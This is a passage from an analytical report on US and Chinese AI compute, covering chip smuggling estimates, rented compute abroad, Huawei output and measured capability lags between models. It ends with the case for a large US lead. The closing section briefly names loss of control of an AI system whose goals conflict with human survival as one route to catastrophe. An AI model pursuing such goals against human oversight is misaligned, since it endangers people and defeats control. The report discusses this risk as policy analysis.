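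A Chinese government speech, which a ChinaTalk reader pointed out, put the country's AI compute at 1,590 exaflops (billions of billions of operations per second) at the end of 2025. If that means 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million for chips inside China. The H100 equivalent would be half as large if the speech meant 8-bit operations.

### Five percent or ten percent of the world's compute

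Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google alone owned about a quarter, the equivalent of around 5 million H100s. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated from customs records and Chinese production that about 10 percent of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in China and 72 percent in the US.

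The two percentages measure different things. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that the ownership estimate uses chipmakers' sales to work out who owns the chips. For China, it counts only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips and leaves out smuggled ones. The customs estimate follows goods to the country where they end up. Chinese law does not forbid trade in chips that the US restricts, so smuggled servers can appear in Chinese import records.

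Most of the difference comes from smuggled chips and chips made by Chinese companies other than Huawei, which the ownership estimate omits. Epoch AI puts smuggled chips at about 3 percent of world compute. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese chipmakers other than Huawei had sold about 200,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1 percent of a world total of roughly 22 million. Adding both raises the ownership estimate from 5 percent to about 9 percent. Rounding could explain the rest. So could timing, since the customs estimate came out ten months after the date of the ownership estimate.

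Neither percentage includes the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Including that compute, ChinaTalk estimates that China had access to about an eighth of the world's total.

### How Epoch AI estimated smuggling

The 3 percent comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which gives a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Smuggled chips would be about a third of the compute inside China at the median, and more than half at the top of the range.

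Epoch AI estimated the flow of smuggled chips in two ways, by looking at chips diverted from the legal supply chain and at chips sold in China. For the first estimate, it added up the chips in court cases and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 157,000 chips with the computing power of 282,000 H100s.

Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of that compute. In the first, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a front company, which passed them on to China. In the second, Bloomberg reported that a company called Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Courts had not tested most of the allegations, and prosecutors explicitly trace only $510 million of the servers to China in the Supermicro indictment.

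Epoch AI reduced the total alleged in the cases to allow for false claims and chips that never arrived, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. It assumed that reporters and prosecutors had detected about a quarter of the smuggling, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allowed for anything from 10 to 80 percent. Its median estimate was about 530,000 H100-equivalents. At a detection rate of a quarter, about 130,000 of these would have been detected, less than half the total alleged.

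On the Chinese side, Epoch AI estimated sales by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. The Wall Street Journal had found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the New York Times had found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. Epoch AI assumed there were 20 to 200 dealers in 2025, most selling between 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and added about a fifth for buyers who avoid dealers. Its median estimate was 700,000 chips, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

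The published figure is the average of two estimates, and its range is narrower than either of theirs. That would be justified if the estimates were independent, but some cases appear in both, and a few newspapers supplied much of the evidence for each. The real uncertainty is probably wider than the published range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 is lower mainly because it assumed that more of the smuggled chips were Hoppers, whereas Epoch AI assumed that about half of those smuggled in 2025 were the faster Blackwells. Both estimates are sensitive to single events. For example, news of the Supermicro case raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

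Trade statistics offer evidence of smuggling that does not depend on catching smugglers. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI. Smugglers have good reason to mislead Malaysian customs officers and little reason to mislead Chinese ones, which could explain the gap. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* dates the suspicious trade to between April 2024 and June 2025.

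At the prices in the Supermicro case, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. But trade records also disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country, and not every server contains AI chips. The 180,000 cannot be added to Epoch AI's median, because some of the same chips may be in both.

### Chips rented abroad

Rented compute is the largest item in ChinaTalk's count and the least certain. ChinaTalk listed known foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies and estimated a range of possible sizes for each. It added allowances for clouds in America, Europe and the rest of Asia, then multiplied the result by a factor to account for undiscovered deals. The biggest single entry is ByteDance's cluster in Johor, which it runs with Oracle. ChinaTalk asked the four large American cloud companies how much of their compute serves Chinese customers,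 and none would give a figure.

An October 2026 study by the Institute for Progress also put rented compute at about 1 million H100-equivalents, according to ServerNews. Its total for all four channels was 4.6 million, well above ChinaTalk's 2.8 million, but that total includes most of another year of Chinese production and smuggling. The think tank expected rented compute to reach 2.8 million and the total 8.8 million by the end of 2027. It made this forecast before BIS issued its November rule on remote access, which may prevent much of the growth.

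The delay in sending data over long distances seems unlikely to stop Chinese companies from using rented chips for large training runs, though ChinaTalk cited it as a reason to doubt that they could. The chips exchange data with each other inside the data centre, and the developer only has to send the training material in and copy the finished model out. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

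American officials believe that Chinese companies train AI models abroad. In July 2026, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios claimed that Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, had bought servers with Blackwell GB300 chips and had also used GB300s in Thailand, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*.

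### Traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models

In November 2026 a research group called Unemployment Labs published technical evidence that Chinese developers had used Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Barik reports in *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips to train its most advanced AI* that the group examined the parameters of open-weight models.

Before training, a developer fills the model with random numbers. On Nvidia chips, many cores generate these numbers at the same time, each filling its own set of positions, so the arrangement depends on how many cores the chip has. Hopper chips have 132, the Blackwell B200 and B300 have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 versions have 152. Training changes the numbers but leaves a faint trace of their starting values.

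The researchers regenerated the starting numbers for different core counts and checked which version matched the published parameters. With the wrong core count, the numbers did not match, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*. They also tested the method on 24 models whose developers had named their hardware, and it was right every time.

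Six Chinese models released since April 2026 were consistent with the use of Nvidia's Blackwell chips: two from DeepSeek, two from Moonshot, and one each from MiniMax and Ant Group. The only other explanation the group could find was specially configured AMD chips, which it ruled out for one DeepSeek model and thought very unlikely for the other five.

The trace identifies the chips that produced the starting numbers, but a developer could in principle train on others. The researchers wrote that their result "supports, without proving, the inference that Blackwell also performed the training", according to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*. They also could not tell where the chips were, so the developers may have rented Blackwells abroad, which was generally legal when these models came out. According to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic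 are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*, a US official told Reuters that the chips DeepSeek used were probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, but he gave no evidence.

The study provides little information about China's total computing power. It estimated that five training runs together used about 12,000 Blackwells, with a plausible range of 7,000 to 22,000, and the researchers had little confidence in these numbers. Twelve thousand Blackwells have about as much computing power as 30,000 H100s, which is under 2 percent of China's total. The method also cannot show whether anyone trained on licensed H200s, because the H100, H800 and H200 all leave the same trace.

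### Huawei's output and the memory shortage

Chinese-made chips, most of which come from Huawei, are the source of China's computing power that Washington can influence least. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and would make 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 figure matches the Wall Street Journal's reporting on Huawei's own plans. Those 1.5 million chips have about as much computing power as 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia was on course to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, equal to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output would be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's in computing power.

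The shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) still limits Huawei's output. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before the American controls of December 2024 took effect, enough for one to two million Ascends. Epoch AI expected them to use up the last of it in 2026. It divided that year's production by the source of the memory:

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
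| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only about a sixth of the chips use Chinese HBM. Huawei got around the HBM shortage with the 950PR, which has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C. Huawei intends the chip for processing users' prompts, which takes more arithmetic and less memory traffic than generating answers.

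Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028 using only Chinese HBM, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output. Smuggling could not close the gap, because even with ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories could supply to it in 2028, Huawei would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's output. Chinese memory production should have grown greatly by 2028, and the weakness of Huawei's processors would limit its output almost as much as the HBM shortage.

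Huawei may have two advantages that advertised chip speeds don't reflect. It connects far more chips into one fast system than Nvidia does (384 at present, with 8,192 planned), which can compensate for weak individual chips if the software keeps heavy traffic between neighbouring chips. Chinese developers who lack Nvidia chips also help improve Huawei's software. Epoch AI thought this could eventually make Huawei's Ascend chips perform better than their specifications suggest, though Huawei's software was still years behind Nvidia's.

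### Horinger and Colossus 2

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts Huawei's data centre at Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 81,000 H100-equivalents of Chinese-made compute and 170 megawatts. Epoch AI used satellite images to measure the cooling equipment on the buildings, calculated how much heat it could remove, and from that estimated the site's electricity use and number of chips. The site's substation and backup generators gave similar figures for power, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, which puts the contents at about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs.

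Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, is about 14 times as big as Horinger. It belongs to SpaceX, which bought xAI. The size ratio implies that Colossus 2 holds about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, more than half of mainland China's total at the end of 2025, as implied by Epoch AI's figures. Horinger should reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, but Colossus 2 is growing too.

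The difference comes from China's chips, not a shortage of electricity. Nvidia's latest models do about 2.5 times as much work for the same power. China has plenty of electricity, and Horinger's substation could supply far more than the site uses.

Chinese developers can find clusters of Horinger's size more easily abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported that 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia were for ByteDance, according to The Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*. They would provide about as much computing power as 90,000 H100s.

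### What the H200s added

Early forecasts assumed that China would import H200s in large numbers, and McGuire based his calculation on three million in 2026. As of November, Nvidia had sold Chinese customers at most about 89,000 in its latest quarter and few before that. That is 3 percent of McGuire's figure and about a ninth of what the American cap would have allowed. McGuire was describing a possible policy and wrote before BIS set the cap, but neither he nor the Institute for Progress accounted for Beijing keeping the chips out.

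The Institute for Progress forecast that the US would gain 21 to 49 times as much new compute as China in 2026 without exports or smuggling. A rough check using Epoch AI's production figures gives a ratio of 19, assuming that 72 percent of Nvidia's 2026 output, or 16.6 million H100-equivalents, stays in the US and that China gains only Huawei's output. Adding 89,000 H200s to China's total lowers the ratio to 17, and adding three million would have lowered it to about 4.

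Chips last for several years, so China's total stock is a better measure of what developers can use. Epoch AI's smuggling report implies that this stock was about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, counting an H200 as one H100. Known smuggling cases account for nearly 300,000, equal to a quarter of China's legal and home-made compute. That compute must therefore be about 1.2 million, and the report's median estimate for smuggling adds 660,000.

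For the US, the calculation takes 72 percent of the world stock at the end of 2025 (about 22 million) plus Nvidia's 2026 output:

0.72 × (22 million + 23 million) ≈ 32.4 million.

Adding Huawei's 2026 output to China's 1.9 million gives about 2.8 million. The last column of the table shows the American figure divided by the Chinese one after adding the H200s.

| H200s in mainland China | Number | China's end-2025 stock plus H200s | Increase | US multiple, end of 2026 |
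|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.90 million | – | 11.7 |
| Delivered, at most | 89,000 | 1.99 million | 5% | 11.3 |
| Delivered, plus those in Hong Kong | 689,000 | 2.59 million | 36% | 9.3 |
| US cap, central estimate | 787,500 | 2.69 million | 41% | 9.1 |
| US cap, highest estimate | 1,000,000 | 2.90 million | 53% | 8.6 |

The multiples leave out chips smuggled into China in 2026, which would lower them, and American chips from companies other than Nvidia, which would raise them. The second omission is large. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is more than China's whole stock at the end of 2025.

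The deliveries therefore barely changed the gap in computing power between the two countries. At its 2026 rate, Nvidia ships 89,000 H100-equivalents in about a day and a half. The range of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate is almost 15 times the size of the deliveries, so nobody could detect the deliveries' effect in the totals. Deliveries up to the full cap would have cut the ratio of US to Chinese computing power by about a fifth and given Chinese companies nearly as much compute as Huawei makes in a year.

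The cap would have mattered more for running models. At 4,800 gigabytes per second each, 787,500 H200s have about the same total memory bandwidth as all the chips Huawei was due to make in 2026. But some H200s would have replaced smuggled or rented chips, so the net gain would have been smaller than the table suggests.

Small deliveries can also matter a lot to the company that receives them. The reported 10,000 H200s per company have about as much computing power as 4,000 Blackwells, and the training runs in the Unemployment Labs study used about 2,400 Blackwells on average. If the study's estimates are right, one delivery would be enough for a training run of that size.

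The withdrawal of the AI diffusion rule may have narrowed the gap more than the H200 approval did. ByteDance's 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia total about 1.3 billion TPP at the B200's legal rating. The rule would have limited all of Malaysia to 790 million TPP through 2027, unless its government signed an agreement or the data centre's owner earned trusted status. Renting a million H100-equivalents would reduce US computing power from 11.7 times China's to 8.6 times, the same reduction as from a million H200s.

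Much of that renting would probably have happened anyway, and there is no public data on how much of it the withdrawal made possible. But if the withdrawal accounts for even a tenth of the computing power Chinese companies rent, it gave them more than all the H200 deliveries did.

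## How far Chinese models trailed US models, 2025 to 2026

By late 2026, American developers had roughly eleven times as much compute as Chinese developers, yet most evaluators put the best Chinese models only four to eight months behind. Estimates of the lag can differ by several months depending on the method. Some people concluded that the gap had closed, but they were looking at price or popularity, which are different measures.

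### From test scores to months

A benchmark is a set of tasks with checkable answers, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. To measure the gap on a given day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model available and finds the last date when the leading US model scored no higher. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal.

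In July 2025, Alibaba released a Qwen3 model that scored 145.3. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 144.0 in late March and OpenAI's o3 had scored 146.8 on 16 April, so US models had passed Qwen3's level three to four months earlier. By the end of December, no Chinese model had passed o3, and the gap had grown to more than eight months. Measured this way, the gap grows every day until a Chinese company releases a better model, so an average is more useful than any single reading. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14.

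Small differences in score can also change the estimated lag a lot. GLM-5.1, which the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai) released in April 2026, scored 149.94, just under GPT-5's 150.00. If a Chinese model has to beat an American one to catch up, GLM-5.1 was eight months behind. If coming within a point is enough, it had matched every American model released before Google's Gemini 3 Pro and was less than five months behind.

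Epoch AI used a looser rule when it measured open-weight models from January to May 2026. It recalculated the index many times on randomly resampled test results and counted an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5 percent of the reruns. By that rule, the best open models, which were Chinese, trailed by four months on average. Requiring a strictly higher score increased the lag to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, or nearly seven months of progress at the rate of 14 points a year that the best models have gained since September 2024, by Epoch AI's count.

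The US government's evaluators borrow their method from the statistics of school exams. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. It assumes that

P(the model solves the task) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − δ)))

and finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. Hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics all count equally. CAISI reports ability on a scale where 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task.

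CAISI (2026) scored the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times V4 Pro's, so on a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4 Pro would succeed about once in 15 attempts. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
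| High-school competition maths (OTIS-AIME) | 100% | 97% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 96% | 90% |
| Fixing real software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

The first three tests are public, and strong models score so high on two of them that the scores can show little difference between them. PortBench and the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used are not public, so developers cannot easily tune models to them. DeepSeek's own report, which relied on other benchmarks, put V4 Pro level with American models that were two months old.

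CAISI belongs to the department that runs the chip controls, so readers might suspect it of favouring tests that show a large gap. It says it chose its tests before seeing any results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA score to check that it was running the model properly. The hacking test result is less certain than the others because CAISI estimated it from a sample of the tasks.

### Percentages, prices and customers

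Many news reports gave the gap as a percentage, which made China's lag look much less serious. Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7 percent in April 2026 (Caixin Global, 2026). According to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June, down from 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. The state newspaper's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) called a gap of around 3 percent in October the lowest on record, although Stanford's April figure was lower.

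Percentage gaps in test scores do not convert directly into months of lag. In the CAISI results, V4 Pro scored 3 percent below GPT-5.5 on the maths competition and 55 percent below it on the hacking test. On the Epoch index, the gap of 8 points out of 158 is only 5 percent, but US companies took more than half a year to cover it.

How much cheaper Chinese models are depends on which American model they are compared with. Bloomberg Businessweek and the testing company Vals AI had seven models build the same online coffee shop, and most of the sites worked perfectly, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026). The job cost $11.91 with Moonshot's Kimi K3 and $4.08 with Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max. It cost $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5, but $4.35 with OpenAI's cheap model, GPT-5.6 Luna. CAISI also found a smaller price advantage when it compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini,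 an American model of similar ability. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53 percent less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41 percent more.

Much commercial work consists of tasks that nearly every model can do, and these tasks don't help measure the gap between the best US and Chinese models. El Financiero reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase have adopted Chinese models. The San Francisco startup Polsia cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a model from the Shanghai company MiniMax. Its founder said he would use Anthropic's models if cost were no problem. Adoption has not brought Chinese companies comparable revenue, since open-weight models are easy to adopt but hard to charge for. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

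### From DeepSeek R1 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, a month after OpenAI released o1. R1 scored 139.3 on the Epoch index, about three points below o1. DeepSeek claimed that R1 cost only $6 million to train. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, and the investor Marc Andreessen called R1 AI's Sputnik moment.

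Epoch AI estimates that R1's training took 4 × 10²⁴ operations, which 2,000 H800s could do in 23 days at peak speed. A cost of several million dollars is therefore believable for the training run, excluding the experiments behind it. Elon Musk's xAI used nearly 90 times as many operations for Grok 3, released a month later, but the version Epoch AI tested scored slightly lower than R1. The comparison is a little unfair to xAI, because R1's step-by-step reasoning gave it an advantage, but it shows that far more compute doesn't always produce a higher score. The Trump administration's decisions played no part in R1's development, because DeepSeek built it on H800s, whose free sale to China had ended in 2023.

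Chinese progress then slowed. The best Chinese score in Epoch AI's 2025 figures stayed at 145.3 from July to December, by which time Gemini 3 Pro had reached 154.0. In CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek, in autumn 2025, US models did better on almost all of the 19 benchmarks, with the widest gaps in software engineering and hacking. CAISI also found DeepSeek's models more expensive to use, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. In November CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the best Chinese model so far but behind the leading American ones.

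Chinese models advanced faster in 2026. Kimi K2.5 passed o3 in January, nine months after o3's release, and Kimi K2.6 reached 151.6 in April. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June and described it as falling between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) placed it level with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and on hacking, level with Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. GLM-5.2 solved 42 percent of the tasks on PortBench, compared with 61 percent for Opus 4.8 and 78 percent for GPT-5.5.

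Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on 16 July, was the strongest evidence that Chinese models had caught up. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the newest American models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, at designing web pages on Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. Across the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up and that the usual estimate of a six- to eight-month gap no longer held, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

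A week later, the British and American government evaluators UK AISI and CAISI published a much less flattering result for K3 in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). When K3 attacked 41 known weaknesses in the engine that runs web pages in Chrome, it never gained full control, while the best US models did so 20 times on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and the best US models reached 28.5, though K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, which only a few models had ever done. These results were preliminary and covered only hacking, so they do not contradict K3's strong showing in web design.

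The same month, the UK AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months, again on cyber tasks only.

| Period or model | Basis of the comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese models, 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI's index | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI's index | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter rule |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI, five subjects | about 8 months |
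| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI, overall | about 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI, hacking only | about 4 months |
| July 2026 | UK AI Security Institute, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 against Claude Opus 5.5, autumn 2026 | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |

The latest scores suggest that the gap was widening again. On 27 November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. These scores are not comparable with the summer's because Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests in ways that hurt Chinese models slightly. The article forecast that the lag could reach nine months.

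All of these figures may be too low. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, and that US companies sometimes hold back their strongest models. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, observes that evaluations consistently showed a Chinese lag over the previous year while commentators kept describing China as about to win. She attributes their view to anxiety as much as to evidence (*Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*).

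### Before and after each loosening

If the loosening helped Chinese developers, the gap should have shrunk some time after each step, because a company has to install its chips, train a model on them for weeks or months, and then refine and test it. There is no standard published figure for this delay, but half a year seems a reasonable guess, and three months would be quick.

The gap between US and Chinese models grew after the US loosened controls on the H20 chip in July 2025. Qwen3 was 1.5 points below o3 that month, but by December the best Chinese model was almost nine points below Gemini 3 Pro. The new licences had little effect on the gap because they brought China only about 5,000 chips. The April ban on the H20 probably did not cause the plateau in Chinese models, since Chinese companies had stocked up on the chip just before the ban and it was little use for training.

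The H200 arrived too late to help the models released by the end of 2026. Most deliveries came in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Even if models appeared only three months after the chips were delivered, the first to benefit from most of those chips would appear in January 2027. DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 all came out before that quarter's chips arrived.

The withdrawal of the AI diffusion rule in May 2025 is the only loosening whose timing fits the strong Chinese releases of spring and summer 2026. Companies had about a year before those releases to rent Blackwell chips abroad, and six Chinese models from that period show signs of having used them. But the rule might not have stopped these training runs. Five of the runs are thought to have used about 12,000 Blackwells, which total 432 million TPP at the B200's legal rating, a little over half of Malaysia's ceiling under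 the rule. Licence checks might still have discouraged some data centres from serving Chinese customers, or made it harder to smuggle the chips into China, if any went there.

### Learning from American models

Chinese developers also gain from following closely behind American ones. The best-known method is distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a strong model many questions, records its answers and any visible reasoning steps, and trains its own model to reproduce them. This costs far less than finding out by trial and error what a good answer looks like. Observers widely believe that distillation explains much of China's progress, though several leading Chinese companies deny it, according to Tom's Hardware. American companies have begun hiding their models' reasoning, and Anthropic described new defences in October 2026.

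ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models would be 13 to 14 months behind American ones, instead of six or seven, if their developers could not follow American work. It calls this following "drafting", a term from cycling, because distillation is only part of it. Followers also know which methods have already worked, can buy the same training material for less, and pick up ideas from published research, gossip and sometimes espionage. The estimate is necessarily a guess, because the scenario is hypothetical.

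The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raised the possibility that Kimi K3's uneven results could be a sign of distillation. US companies' safeguards block many requests for help with hacking, so a model trained on US models' answers would have had few answers about hacking to learn from. But GLM-5.2 doesn't fit this explanation, because CAISI found it closer to the US models on hacking than overall.

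More chips are also of limited help to a company that copies the leader's models. If it copies well, it can come close to the leader with little compute, but it cannot copy a model that has not been built.

### Did the controls make Chinese developers more efficient?

R1 is the evidence usually cited for Jensen Huang's claim that the controls spurred Chinese innovation. Jin and colleagues report that research on compressing models, and on adapting them by changing only a few of their parameters, gained ground in China after 2022. The startups Moonshot and Zhipu also moved towards publishing their models. A company short of chips has a reason to do this, since outside developers then improve its models and run them on their own hardware.

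But the Chinese government was already promoting open collaboration in its 2015 "Internet Plus" strategy, seven years before the first AI chip rules. Costs were also falling everywhere. Jin and colleagues cite a Stanford estimate that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Some of China's efficiency gains would therefore have come without controls. American companies can also adopt the methods that Chinese companies publish, and have more compute to use them on.

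Chinese AI companies still seemed to need Nvidia chips, and reportedly kept ordering them by the million. Reuters reported in November 2026 that Zhipu had delayed its release schedule because it lost access to advanced chips (Tom's Hardware). The new American rule on remote access had been in force for only about a week, so suppliers may have withdrawn early. Bloomberg reported that data centres in the region now had spare capacity, which suggests that Chinese customers had been using much of it. Meanwhile, DeepSeek was rewriting its software for Huawei's chips.

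The capability gap also depends on how fast American models improve. According to Epoch AI, the best models have gained 14 points a year on its index since OpenAI introduced reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning. A seven-month lag equals 3.5 points at the slower rate and about 8 at the faster one. The capability gap could therefore more than double even if Chinese developers stayed seven months behind.

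### What the loosening can explain

A rough calculation shows how much the extra chips could have mattered at most. The compute for a leading training run grew 4.2-fold a year by McGuire's estimate, so one can ask how much of a year's growth a given addition to China's stock represents. If the stock grows by a fraction x, the answer in months is

12 × ln(1 + x) / ln(4.2).

The 89,000 H200s that China may have received added 5 percent to its stock of about 1.9 million H100-equivalents, or about 12 days. The full US cap of roughly 787,500 would have added 41 percent, or three months. By the same measure, all the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad is worth about three and a half months. If the end of the diffusion rule accounts for a tenth of that compute, its effect is about two weeks.

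These figures are probably too high. The formula predicts that the US, with 11.7 times as much compute, would lead by about 20 months, but the measured lead is closer to seven. Part of the difference comes from drafting, and part from US companies dividing their chips among rival projects and hundreds of millions of users. The formula also ignores improvements in methods, which would reduce the number of months each extra chip is worth. However, it assumes the chips are spread evenly across the industry, and a company that received 10,000 H200s might gain more than the average.

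Licensed H20s and H200s therefore cannot explain any visible change in the capability gap up to the end of 2026. The withdrawal of the diffusion rule may have helped Chinese developers by making it easier to rent Blackwells, but the effect is too small, and too mixed up with the effects of smuggling and drafting, to separate from month-to-month noise in the measurements. The H200 sales could have cut the lag by up to about three months if Beijing had allowed imports up to the full cap. Any effect of the chips that did arrive would appear only in models released in 2027.

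## Whether a large US lead lowers or raises catastrophic risk

In late 2026 the best American models were about seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and licensed chip sales had hardly changed that. A longer lead might reduce one risk of AI catastrophe and increase another. Someone could use AI to make a biological weapon or shut down a country's infrastructure, which researchers call misuse. Developers could lose control of a system whose goals conflict with human survival. Governments could also go to war over who has the most powerful AI.

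### The case for a large lead

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the chip controls in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), a few days after DeepSeek's R1 shook investors. He predicted that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, and thought that building it would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. If China could not get the chips, he argued, only the US and its allies would have such models, at least for a time. He called this a "unipolar" world (quoted in 404 Media, *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important*). Because AI can help design better AI, he added, a temporary lead might become a durable advantage.

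Amodei worried mainly about power. He expected that if the two countries had equally good AI, China could put more of its talent and money into military uses. But controls might not produce the lead he wanted. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published the same week, argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress, an argument Jensen Huang later took up.

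Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the safety argument for a large lead in 2024. He wanted the US far enough ahead to "cash in" part of its lead, if necessary, by spending some months on making its systems safe. It could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Anthropic combined the arguments for a lead in a policy paper, *2028* (2026), which argued that tighter chip controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. If Chinese developers were close behind, Anthropic expected companies to release models sooner and test them less, and governments to hesitate over regulation. It also thought that talks with China on AI safety would go best if the US had a large advantage. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies it wants to hold back, so it would gain from these policies even if the safety argument were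 wrong.

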